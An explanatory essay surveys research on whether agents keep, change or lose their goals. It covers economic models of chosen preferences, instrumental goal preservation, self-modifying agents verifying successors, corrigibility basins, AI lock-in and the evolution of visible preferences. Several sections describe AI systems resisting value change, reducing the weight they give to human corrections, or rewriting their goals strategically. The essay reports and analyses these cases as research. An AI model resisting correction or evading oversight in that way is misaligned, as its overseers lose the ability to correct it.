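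Bernheim's model also lets people mix worldviews, which produces real basins. Suppose the nun's values would give a legal career a score of 5, and w is 0.2. A woman whose outlook is 95 percent lawyer and 5 percent nun scores the career at 9.8 and the convent at 9.36. She sheds her doubts and becomes wholly a lawyer again, since she will enjoy the career more without them. If her outlook is only 90 percent lawyer, she scores the career at 9.6 and the convent at 9.92, so she converts. The boundary between the two basins is at about 92 percent lawyer. It falls to about 85 percent when w is 0.1, and reaches 100 percent when w is 2/7, so the lawyer's basin disappears.

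With no flexibility (w = 0), the woman with 5 percent doubts would have no reason to shed them, because she would live the same life either way and wouldn't count the extra enjoyment. A small positive w gives her a reason, but each further increase in w narrows the basin.

A temporary event can still move her out of it. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* proves that a long enough ban on one option makes a person adopt the other worldview at once and keep it after the ban ends. If the bar suspended the lawyer for long enough and the convent were her only alternative, she would convert for good, provided w is above zero.

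The result changes if the nun's outlook would make her happier in both lives. Suppose that with that outlook, the legal career would score 12 instead of 5. With w at 0.2, going straight into the convent still scores only 8.8 against the 10 she has now, so she refuses. Yet Bernheim and his co-authors prove that she ends up there for any flexibility between 0 and 1. A little of the nun's outlook makes her legal career more enjoyable, so she adopts it. With her outlook slightly changed, she finds a little more acceptable, and eventually she prefers the convent. She can see where this leads, but the move is far off and she discounts it. She chose every step, so this isn't drift, although she would have rejected the final result at the start.

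A naive person believes each time that she has changed for the last time. She switches only to a life that scores higher by its own worldview than the old life did by the old one, so she can't return to a life she has left. If she has a finite number of options, she must eventually stop changing.

These results are about a model and don't show how flexible real people are. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) presents a related model in which a person notices some attribute of the options, such as a job candidate's experience, and decides whether it should matter to her from then on. The paper also gives conditions under which a record of choices would refute the model.

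### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute Omohundro's argument that it is rational for an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to its goals. Suppose a machine stops wanting paperclips at noon. Until then, it takes every step that making paperclips requires. After noon it ignores paperclips, but this isn't a failure because it no longer wants them, so Southan, Ward and Semler find no moment at which it acts irrationally.

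The paper is right that means-end reasoning alone doesn't set w to zero, because I-want-it-now goals give an agent no reason to preserve them. A machine that cares only about the paperclips it makes today loses nothing today by wanting something else tomorrow. One might object that the machine still wants paperclips when it abandons the goal. The realistic agent finds fault with the change on those grounds, but it does so because its designers made it judge all later times by its current utility function.

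That leaves open whether real systems will judge the future by their present values. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the forum post that announced the paper, thinks it plausible that they will. The commenter's reasons are that humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked more generally what decision theory implies for an agent whose desires are picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires. This points the same way as Omohundro's argument, but a bias across random desires is weaker than a prediction about any one agent, and training doesn't pick goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point against a theorem about AIs avoiding shutdown,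 arguing that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from facts about most rearrangements of its values.

### Why would the goals be fixed in the first place?

All of this assumes an agent that already has a definite goal and uses it to judge every option. In a forum post titled *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect such an agent. The post describes an assumed structure in which a single unchanging goal, separate from all the agent's abilities, determines which of them the agent uses. An agent built this way would protect its goal, but that doesn't explain how it came to be built this way.

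People are the obvious counterexample to the claim that an agent would choose to keep its values, since their goals change over the years and they often welcome the change. They also plan and reason well across many parts of life without one fixed goal governing everything they do, and humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring one. The question matters for alignment. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) repeats the claim that agents with one fixed goal are bound to be hard to align, while an agent more like a person might remain open to persuasion.

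*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* answers with an argument from selection pressure in training. Training keeps whatever does well at the task it measures, which seems to favour agents that pursue that task consistently. A critic replies that a clever agent with some other goal could do equally well in training, so selection wouldn't favour one over the other. The critic adds that the argument is about which goal a fixed-goal agent would have, and gives no reason to think that minds naturally have fixed goals.

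Another reply is that even if goals start out unfixed, agents would fix them. One commenter on the original post imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The human and the wolf want very different things, and each spends effort undoing the other's work. In a simplified version, they alternate daily, and each values a day under its own control at 10 and a day under the other's at 0, for an average of 5. Both would agree to merge into one creature whose days scored 7 by both standards. Each would like even more to get rid of the other and have 10 every day. So although Alice's goals are unstable, on any given day she has a reason to make them stable.

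This is a good answer to part of the objection, since it shows that an agent needn't begin with fixed goals to end up with them. But it assumes that Alice judges the future by the values she holds at the time, meaning her w is close to zero. If she gave enough weight to how much the wolf enjoys its nights, she might look forward to the full moon. The reply replaces the assumption that goals stay the same over time with a weaker one about how an agent judges the future at each moment, but training still has to produce an agent that satisfies it.

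Partly flexible agents might make themselves less flexible on their own. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* also covers people who can choose their flexibility along with their worldview. When the lawyer slides towards the convent step by step, she makes herself as inflexible as she can for as long as she plans to keep practising law. This slows the slide, because her later selves will give less weight to the nun's view, but it stops the slide only if she can reduce her flexibility to zero.

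A mind with many values, each active in different situations, might change in yet another way. Another commenter describes someone who lives by rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice" and then has to choose between charities. Her rules give little guidance, so she takes up utilitarianism (the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing). But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing, so she restricts it wherever it conflicts with her old rules. Her old values have influenced how she added a new one. An agent like this could welcome some changes to its values and resist others, so neither "keep" nor "change" would describe it well.

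If an agent does fix its goals, it keeps the ones it has at the time. Human Alice and the wolf both want stability, but each wants its own goals to last. If a cure becomes available while Alice is human, she takes it and the wolf is gone, but if the wolf gets to the cure first, it destroys it.

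## Can a self-modifying agent repair errors in its values, or does it compound them?

The realistic agent in Everitt's model keeps its values because it always chooses the best option by its own standard, including when it chooses whether to modify itself. A real machine has limited time to compute, so it will sometimes choose an option that is only nearly the best, and some of those options will be changes to itself.

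### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much damage such mistakes can do. They kept Everitt's scoring, in which each step is worth at most 1 and γ is the discount factor. Their agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, gets no reward or penalty for the rewriting itself, and has no overseer to correct it. They considered four flaws:

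- The agent chooses imperfectly, so its plan can be worth up to ε less than the best one.
- Its values are slightly wrong.
- Its beliefs about how the world responds are slightly wrong.
- It is too impatient, meaning that its γ is too low.

The table applies their worst-case formulas with γ = 0.9, so an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards. The error is 0.01 in every row, but it is measured in total value for imperfect choice, value per step for wrong values, and probability for wrong beliefs.

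| Flaw | Loss from step 1 on | From step 20 on | From step 50 on | From step 70 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Wrong values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Only the harm from imperfect choice grows with time, and it grows exponentially until there is no value left to lose. An agent with slightly wrong values but perfect judgement sees no gain in adopting different ones, so its error neither grows nor shrinks, as we would expect on the flat ground described in the last section. The limit on the harm from an agent's impatience is also constant.

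Discounting makes imperfect choice worse. At step 1, the agent gives a loss at step 50 only about 0.6 percent of its full weight, so an agent that tolerates a discounted loss of 0.01 could accept a loss of 1.7 at that step. It could even adopt a successor that works perfectly until step 67 and then never does anything useful again, because the discounted loss is less than 0.01.

An equally careless agent that can't modify itself avoids this problem. At step 67 it chooses again with the same tolerance, sees that it would now lose 10 by staying idle, and starts working. By then, the self-modifying agent has already handed control to a successor that might not share its standards.

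This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent would pick such a successor. The agent loses almost nothing by its own discounted measure, so the result matters mainly to people who care about step 67 regardless of that discounting. Greater patience also delays the possible loss. With γ at 0.99, the same tolerance permits a total loss only after more than 900 steps.

### Can an agent verify its successor?

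An agent could try to avoid these mistakes by checking each successor before switching to it. The strictest check is a mathematical proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this approach in agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a program runs a power station and acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. To hand over control to a faster version with the same rule and axioms, it must prove that the handover is safe. It can't predict everything the new version will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the new version. It therefore needs a general guarantee that anything the new version proves safe is actually safe.

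Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents an agent that reasons from consistent axioms from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. The theorem says that for any claim P, such as "opening valve 7 is safe", if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true." Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and the two together yield P, so P is provable. If the system trusts its own proofs about P, it concludes that P is true. It has therefore proved that if S is provable, P is true. This statement is S itself, so S is provable and P follows.

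A program that trusted all proofs from its own axioms could therefore prove that every valve is safe to open, and also that none is. A program can instead trust a successor with weaker axioms, but as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent in the sequence must then reason from a weaker theory than the one before, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this problem is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the first agent then only has to judge particular conclusions, rather than vouch for every conclusion the successor might reach. For a machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge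 and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences like S, and offers two logics that remain consistent.

The obstacle may matter less than it once seemed, because modern AI learns from data and doesn't rely on proofs. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. That removes the obstacle, but it doesn't show that such agents will trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results showing such trust in agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

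If the agent chooses its entire plan at the start, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later self. An agent that decides as it goes does have to, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. The theorem for this agent assumes that such traps don't occur, which is close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

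*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for less, requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Developers of real systems mostly rely on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. For any such checker, someone could write a candidate that runs the checker on itself and works well only if the checker rejects it. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help. A checker that requires a proof of improvement can avoid accepting bad rewrites, but it will miss infinitely many good ones.

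The guarantee returns if the checker considers a finite number of candidates and scores only what each does within a time limit. The checker can then run them all, and a candidate that tries to run the checker inside itself runs out of time. But errors can now build up unnoticed, even if nobody tries to fool the test. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks on a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes it solve one task fast enough but stop solving another. After five rewrites, its score has risen steadily to 5, but it can solve only five tasks, even with more time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

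This applies to values as well as skills. An agent that uses a quick test to judge how well each rewrite of itself serves its goals can approve every rewrite and still serve those goals worse each time.

### Tidying up inconsistent preferences

An agent without a definite preference function has a further reason to change. For example, a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps losing money until she fixes her preferences. Armstrong argues in *Closest stable alternative preferences* that any agent whose choices don't maximise the expected value of some utility function is under pressure to become one whose choices do. The pressure depends on how often the agent's inconsistency leaves it worse off. An agent that makes a single decision faces none, while one that makes trillions of related decisions faces a lot.

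The collector can break her cycle by dropping any one of her three preferences. If she drops C over A, she ranks the stamps A, B, C. If she drops A over B, the order is B, C, A, and if she drops B over C, it is C, A, B. Each repair keeps two of her original preferences but puts a different stamp on top, so she can't identify the right one by consistency alone. Armstrong reports the same problem for an agent that only roughly maximises one utility function, since it might become a perfect maximiser of a different one.

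*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how this pressure could affect language models. A model working on a long project might want to run a certain experiment to help cure a disease, and want to cure the disease to help its users. To do well, it has to notice when the experiment is hopeless and look for another way to cure the disease. But if it gets into the habit of reconsidering any aim whenever doing so might change its next action, it may one day reconsider helping its users. If its commitment to them wouldn't survive that scrutiny, getting better at planning would lead the model to abandon it.

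They looked for early signs in two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models quadratic equations chosen so that factoring would fail, and asked them to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the solutions at intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes just before the point where it had actually switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo didn't. In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles in its preferences, and when shown a cycle, it always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep the cycle.

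Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and different wordings of the interruption gave noticeably different answers in the first experiment. The card game also has a clear aim, so a cycle there is a mistake about how to win, and removing it is a real repair. Lucassen and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret the result. More capable models might be approaching a stable set of preferences that includes accepting correction, or one that doesn't.

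### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can also keep its values but lose the means of correcting them, because self-modifications that raise its performance now can reduce its capacity to learn later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this the utility-learning tension in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*.

In the simplest example, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its rewards, it has a reason to give them less weight. If each edit cuts that weight by 10 percent, a correction has about 12 percent of its original effect after twenty edits, although the agent performs its usual tasks as well as ever. The agent might also discard concepts it needs to understand a correction, such as consent, because they don't help it earn rewards. Or it might begin rejecting any edit that would make it easier to teach.

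Wang and colleagues support this with a small simulation. They trained a classifier up to a fixed budget, trained a copy well past it, and then gave both the same limited correction. Accuracy on the original task barely differed, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. The correction improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points in the first classifier and 0.44 in the second. But the reported spread around each figure is more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. At most, the simulation shows that extra training can make a learner slightly harder to correct. Neither classifier modified itself, so the simulation doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become harder to correct.

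The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. A fixed test of behaviour wouldn't reveal the shrinking weight in the example, but giving the agent a small correction and measuring how much it changes would. Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it preserves performance and passes this kind of correction test. The agent must not be able to rewrite the test, or it could optimise the test away. Keeping an agent teachable may reduce its performance, and the paper compares this to a driver keeping a braking distance.

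### The case for a corrigible basin

All these agents judge themselves by their existing standards, whereas Paul Christiano's argument for corrigibility starts from an agent that looks for its standard outside itself.

Suppose two assistants book flights for Maria. Both believe that she wants the cheapest ticket, and both are slightly wrong, because she hates night flights. The first assistant's goal is to buy cheap tickets. If Maria tries to change that goal, she gets in the way of achieving it, and any successor the assistant builds will buy cheap tickets too. The second assistant's goal is to do what Maria wants. It knows that it understands her wishes imperfectly and that she would prefer it to understand them better, so it asks her, listens to the answer, and builds successors that do the same.

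The argument assumes that the agent cares about what the overseer wants, not only about its current guess at what that is, and knows that the guess may be wrong. It also assumes that the agent can tell an improvement from a further mistake, and that the overseer's corrections are good. If all this holds across a range of starting guesses, they converge towards the same point, and the range is a basin. Designers would then only have to give the agent a starting guess within that range.

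The claim that a partly corrigible agent becomes more corrigible is much stronger than the claim that a fully corrigible agent stays corrigible, because a partly corrigible agent might get stuck in another stable state nearby.

A serious objection to both is that the agent's idea of correction can also go wrong. Suppose Maria's assistant reads a great deal about health, and its idea of "what Maria wants" gradually shifts to "what is good for Maria". When she tells it to stop reminding her about the gym, it treats the request as one of her mistakes and corrects for it. The assistant is still sincerely trying to repair its own errors, but the standard it uses to identify them is now wrong.

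An intelligent agent that wants to serve Maria won't choose a change that makes it serve her worse. Defenders of the basin can reply that this argument covers every such case, but it covers only changes the agent chooses. The assistant didn't choose to redefine Maria's wishes. Its definition changed when it learned something, and by the time it could judge the new definition, it was already using it.

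A little arithmetic shows how this could limit the basin. Let e be the error in the agent's idea of what its overseer wants, and suppose that each round of self-correction changes it according to

e(next) = e × (0.5 + e)

The 0.5 means that a nearly accurate agent removes about half of its remaining error each round. The added e means that an agent with a worse idea of the goal makes worse corrections. An error that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and continues toward zero. One that starts at 0.6 grows to 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97. Both agents follow the same procedure with the same good intentions, but the error shrinks only if it starts below 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a real system has such a basin or, if it does, where the boundary lies.

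### Who corrects the overseer?

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai points out that even a perfectly corrigible agent takes on its overseer's faults. The overseer may be wrong about what matters, such as by giving too much weight to a current ideology. She may also revise her views in bad ways, such as by surrounding herself with advisers who agree with her. Or she may make an innocent mistake in a new situation, such as trying an AI-made experience that alters her in ways she didn't foresee.

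Dai argues that the overseer and the AI together form one agent with distorted values. That agent can end up with good values only if there is a basin around human values themselves, as well as one around corrigibility. But if there is a basin around human values, an AI that learns those values and pursues them directly could also start out slightly wrong and still converge. Corrigibility therefore loses part of its advantage over other approaches, whether or not the basin around human values exists.

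One reply in the discussion is that a corrigible AI at least leaves the question of values open, while an AI that acts on its best guess might make that guess permanent. Dai disagrees because an overseer who refuses to hear criticism can make her errors permanent with a corrigible AI's help, whereas people might be able to inspect the values a learning AI had picked up and notice the refusal. A more hopeful reply is that general principles of reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, so a system that begins with roughly sound principles could use them to find its other mistakes faster than it makes new ones. That would help a confused overseer, but probably not one who doesn't want to know about her mistakes.

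Roger Dearnaley tries to state exactly what a basin would require. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, he names three conditions:

1. The AI must be willing to change its utility function, and must see that the present function can't judge the change fairly, since it will always vote for itself.
2. It must know that people want it to share their values, and it must care.
3. Its changes must bring it closer on balance without ever carrying it out of the basin, which takes enough skill to contribute to a difficult research project.

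Everitt's realistic agent refuses to do what the first condition requires. The exception is an agent whose fixed goal is already to do what people want, because learning then changes only its beliefs.

Dearnaley hopes that an AI could reason its way into the basin by recognising that it is fallible and that people built it. A built object, such as a beaver's dam, takes its purpose from its maker, so the AI's purpose is whatever its makers intended, or should have intended. The argument is weak where it moves from having a purpose to wanting to fulfil it. By the same reasoning, Dearnaley says, the purpose of an evolved creature is to pass on its genes, yet many people who understand this use contraception. The argument could guide an AI that already cares what its makers wanted, which is the second condition, but it gives an AI that doesn't care no reason to start.

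### Keeping the original on file

Values can also be repaired without relying on the agent's good intentions. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI systems could keep almost any set of values fixed for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Storage is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of corruption between checks. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400 for three copies and about 1 in 100,000 for five. More efficient codes do better, and keeping copies in distant places protects against earthquakes. The institution could store a whole mind this way and ask it about cases that nobody foresaw, which is impossible with a written constitution.

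Storing a copy of an AI doesn't stop the running AI's values from drifting. The AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning can change its values even if the computer works flawlessly. Forethought suggests that the institution could reset its AIs frequently to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original, brief each differently, and check whether they agree. These measures would push the AIs' values back towards the stored ones, where otherwise nothing would correct the drift.

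Voting removes drift only when the copies go wrong independently. If an argument misleads every copy in the same way, they will all vote for the same mistake. Forethought suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy or technology.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about the storage but less confident about eliminating drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but they have no argument that rules out every source. They also assume that somebody has already worked out how to give an AI the intended goals. That problem remains unsolved, though they think it could be solved with enough time. They claim only that stable values are possible and don't predict that anyone will bring them about.

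Resets and supervisors pull an agent's values back to the stored version, including any mistakes in it. They would catch a change of mind after honest reflection just as they catch drift, unless the founders had decided in advance to allow some changes, such as those that people vote for. If a parliament of 1750 had stored its members' minds and consulted fresh copies on every hard question since, many of the copies would probably have seen the case against slavery as a malfunction.

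## Which preferences survive competition when others can observe them?

Competition can change a population's values even if no member changes its own, as when risk-loving traders go bankrupt and cautious ones remain. In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used this idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, since firms that do anything else should eventually go out of business. By the same reasoning, competition should eliminate agents who care about anything besides their own material payoff.

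Competition favors agents that care only about their own payoff when that payoff depends only on their own choices. For example, a hermit who farms for anything other than a good harvest will get a worse harvest. Competition can favor other preferences when agents affect one another and can see what the others want, because they may treat an agent differently depending on its preferences.

### Selection among preferences

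Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) introduced what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, preferences guide behaviour, behaviour earns a material payoff, and the payoff determines which preferences spread. In Güth and Yaari's example, a taste for reciprocity survives. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the name to a later paper by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, which showed that trustworthiness can also survive if other people can see it.

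Suppose a shopkeeper can sell on credit. If the customer pays later, both gain 1. If he doesn't, he gains 2 and the shopkeeper loses 1. A customer who cares only about money won't pay once he has the goods. But if shopkeepers can tell which customers would feel too guilty to cheat, they give credit only to them. These customers gain 1 each and the others gain nothing, so a customer is better off being prone to guilt, even though it keeps him from gaining 2 by cheating.

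The test for which preferences survive comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price (1973) called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, it earns more on average than any other strategy that a few newcomers use. Let w(x, y) be the payoff from using x against y. Then x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, either w(x, x) is greater than w(y, x), or the two are equal and w(x, y) is greater than w(y, y). In the second case, x does better than y in the rare meetings with newcomers.

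Evolutionarily stable preferences have to pass the same test, but now agents choose their behaviour. When two agents meet, each sees the other's preferences and they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither would rather act differently given what the other does. The test compares what residents and rare newcomers earn on average in these equilibria. This approach assumes that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences spread.

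### Fishing in a shared lake

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a case in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

The first term is her catch, which is smaller when the other person fishes harder. The second is the cost of her effort.

If she cares only about her own payoff, she fishes until more effort would no longer raise it, which happens at x = 5 − y/4. Two such people each choose 4 and earn (10 − 2) × 4 − 16 = 16.

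Suppose a spiteful newcomer values her own payoff minus half of the other person's. She has an extra reason to fish harder, because doing so reduces the other person's catch, and her best effort is x = 5 − y/8. When she meets a payoff maximiser, she chooses about 4.52 and he chooses about 3.87. The table shows what each person earns.

| | Against a payoff maximiser | Against a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|
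| Payoff maximiser earns | 16 | 14.98 |
| Spiteful person earns | 16.02 | 14.81 |

When spiteful people are rare, they nearly always meet payoff maximisers. They then earn about 16.02 while everyone else earns about 16, so spite spreads. But two spiteful people overfish when they meet, so their advantage shrinks as they become more common and disappears when they make up about 13 percent of the population.

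Subtracting half of the other's payoff is too much spite to take over completely. To find the right amount, Alger writes the number in front of y as k, which is −1/2 here, and lets each person add some multiple of the other's payoff to her own. The only evolutionarily stable multiple, or weight, is

k/(2 − k)

In the lake example, this weight is −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. Residents with this weight respond to an effort of x with an effort of 5 − 0.2x. A newcomer who meets a resident therefore earns 7.5x − 0.9x², which is highest at x = 4.17. Residents also choose 4.17 with each other, so a newcomer with any other weight earns less than they do.

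Selection has produced this stable population, in which everyone earns 15.625, less than the 16 that payoff maximisers earned before spite appeared. They would each earn 16.67 if they all limited their effort to 3.33.

### Why visible preferences pay

If a newcomer were programmed to choose an effort of 4.52 and the residents were programmed to choose 4, she would earn 15.73, which is less than 16. An effort of 4 is an evolutionarily stable strategy in Maynard Smith's sense. The spiteful newcomer earns more from the same effort because the other person sees her preferences, expects her to fish hard, and cuts his own effort to 3.87.

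A payoff maximiser could announce that he will choose 4.52, but nobody would believe him, because he would do better with 4.03 if the other player chose 3.87. A spiteful person's announcement is credible because he actually wants to fish that hard. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can gain by committing themselves in advance, and visible preferences are one way to do this.

Commitment can favour kindness as well. Efforts are substitutes when more effort by one person makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other, as in the lake. They are complements when it makes extra effort more worthwhile, as when teammates make each other more productive. Alger and Weibull proved that, among preferences that put some weight on the other's payoff, the stable weight is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. An altruistic teammate works harder, which leads her partner to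 work harder too, and she can gain more from her partner's extra effort than she loses through her own. Alger suggests that efforts were complements in whale hunting and probably substitutes in food production in farming societies.

The next table compares the lake with a team in which k is +1/2.

| | Lake (k = −1/2) | Team (k = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisers earn | 16 | 44.4 |
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −0.2 | 0.33 |
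| People with the stable weight earn | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Most that both could earn equally | 16.7 | 50 |

Which preferences survive depends on how one person's effort changes the other's incentive to work, not on whether that effort helps or harms him. Suppose two neighbours maintain a levee that protects them both. If one does more, the other has less reason to work, so their efforts are substitutes even though each benefits from the other's work. Visible spite is an advantage here because a spiteful neighbour does less, which leaves the other to do more.

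### Almost any distortion can pay

Many preferences besides spite and altruism can outcompete payoff maximisation. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) proves that in almost every game with a continuous range of choices, and for almost any kind of distortion in a player's preferences, a player with some degree of that distortion earns more than a player with none. So a population whose members can see each other's preferences won't converge to pure payoff maximisation.

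This is because a payoff maximiser's effort is already the best response to the other person's, so changing it slightly barely lowers the payoff. In the lake example, a newcomer with a weight of −0.1 fishes at about 4.11 instead of 4. This would lower her payoff by 0.011 if the other person didn't respond, but his response raises it by 0.054. If her weight were −0.01, the loss would be about a hundred times smaller and the gain only about ten times smaller. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore raises a person's payoff, as long as the other person responds to it at all.

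Heifetz and colleagues also give an example with the same payoffs as the lake, but the people are overconfident instead of spiteful. With Alger's numbers, the stable type believes that the 10 in the payoff formula is about 10.5. This type's basin of attraction covers every initial mix of types, provided that the range of possible types includes it. Everyone ends up fishing at 4.21 and earning 15.51. Overconfidence also prevails on the team, where it makes people richer than payoff maximisers would be.

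The proof doesn't cover games with only a few options, such as a choice between cooperating and cheating. A slight distortion might not change anyone's choice in such a game, so it wouldn't affect how the other player responds.

### If any preferences can appear

The spiteful population in the lake is stable against newcomers who put a different weight on the other player's payoff, but newcomers with other kinds of preferences might do better. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) considered every possible preference over the outcomes of a game. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In a symmetric game, an outcome is efficient if the players couldn't all earn more by switching together to another strategy. In the lake, the efficient outcome is for both players to choose 3.33.

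Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, explain this result by a "secret handshake", an idea from Arthur Robson's earlier work. Newcomers spread because they lose nothing when they meet residents, whose behavior they match, and gain when they meet each other and cooperate.

A conformist, who wants only to match the other person's effort, could do this in the lake. When she meets a spiteful resident, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 4.17. Each then earns 15.625, the same as when two residents meet. When two conformists meet, any shared effort is an equilibrium. If they settle on 3.33, they earn 16.67 each, and conformists earn more on average than residents, however few conformists there are.

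This doesn't contradict Alger's result, because the set of preferences she considered doesn't include conformist ones. Her formula gives the weight on the other's payoff that no other weight can beat, but a different kind of preference might still displace it. A population can look stable only because no one has tested it against the preferences that would displace it.

Restricting preferences to such weights also excludes conformity, which can defend cooperation effectively. Altruists who value the other's payoff as much as their own would choose an effort of 3.33 with each other. But when a payoff maximiser arrives and fishes harder, an altruist cuts her effort to 2.86. The payoff maximiser then earns 18.37, so payoff maximisers spread. A conformist instead matches the payoff maximiser's effort. They both choose 4 and earn 16, and the payoff maximiser would have done better as a conformist.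 No newcomer can gain on conformists who choose 3.33 with each other, because they fish harder whenever the newcomer does.

Still, the efficiency result is a better guide to what can destabilise a population than to what will replace it. In Alger and Weibull's definition, preferences are unstable if some newcomers would earn more in at least one equilibrium, but the newcomers may not reach that equilibrium. Two conformists who chose 5 would also be matching each other, yet they would earn only 12.50 each, and conformists who got stuck there would die out.

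An efficient outcome isn't necessarily fair, either. Tu and Juang extend the result to separate populations with fixed roles, such as employers and workers. A stable outcome there must be Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. If an employer and a worker have $100 to divide, a 50–50 split and a 99–1 split are both Pareto-efficient. With three or more populations, some efficient outcomes are no longer stable, even when no group of newcomers could deviate without hurting one of its members, because that member may earn enough in other meetings to make up for the loss.

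### Would an AI change its goals to influence others?

People in these models inherit their preferences, so useful ones take generations to spread. An AI that could edit its own goals could adopt useful ones at once. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that it often would. The strong orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, whatever environment the agent is in. Miller and colleagues reply that among powerful rivals, a smart enough AI would see the advantage in changing its goals, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

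They say that an AI would normally want to change its goals only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to serve its current goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so it would keep its goals.

This seems to conflict with the theorem by Everitt and colleagues that a realistic agent never adopts goals that would make it perform worse by its present ones. But in their model, changing a goal affects the world only through the agent's later actions. If others can read the goal, the change itself influences them, as a threat or a promise would. The realistic agent still judges the future by its present goals, but replacing those goals can now be the best way to achieve them.

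To test the argument, suppose two machines fish in the lake. Each initially cares only about its own payoff and can read the other's goals. If one machine gives itself a weight of −0.2 on the other's payoff, it earns 16.07 instead of 16, and the other earns 15.58. The other machine can then raise its earnings to 15.625 by making the same change. Each machine earns more by making this change, whatever the other does, but when both make it, both earn less than the original 16.

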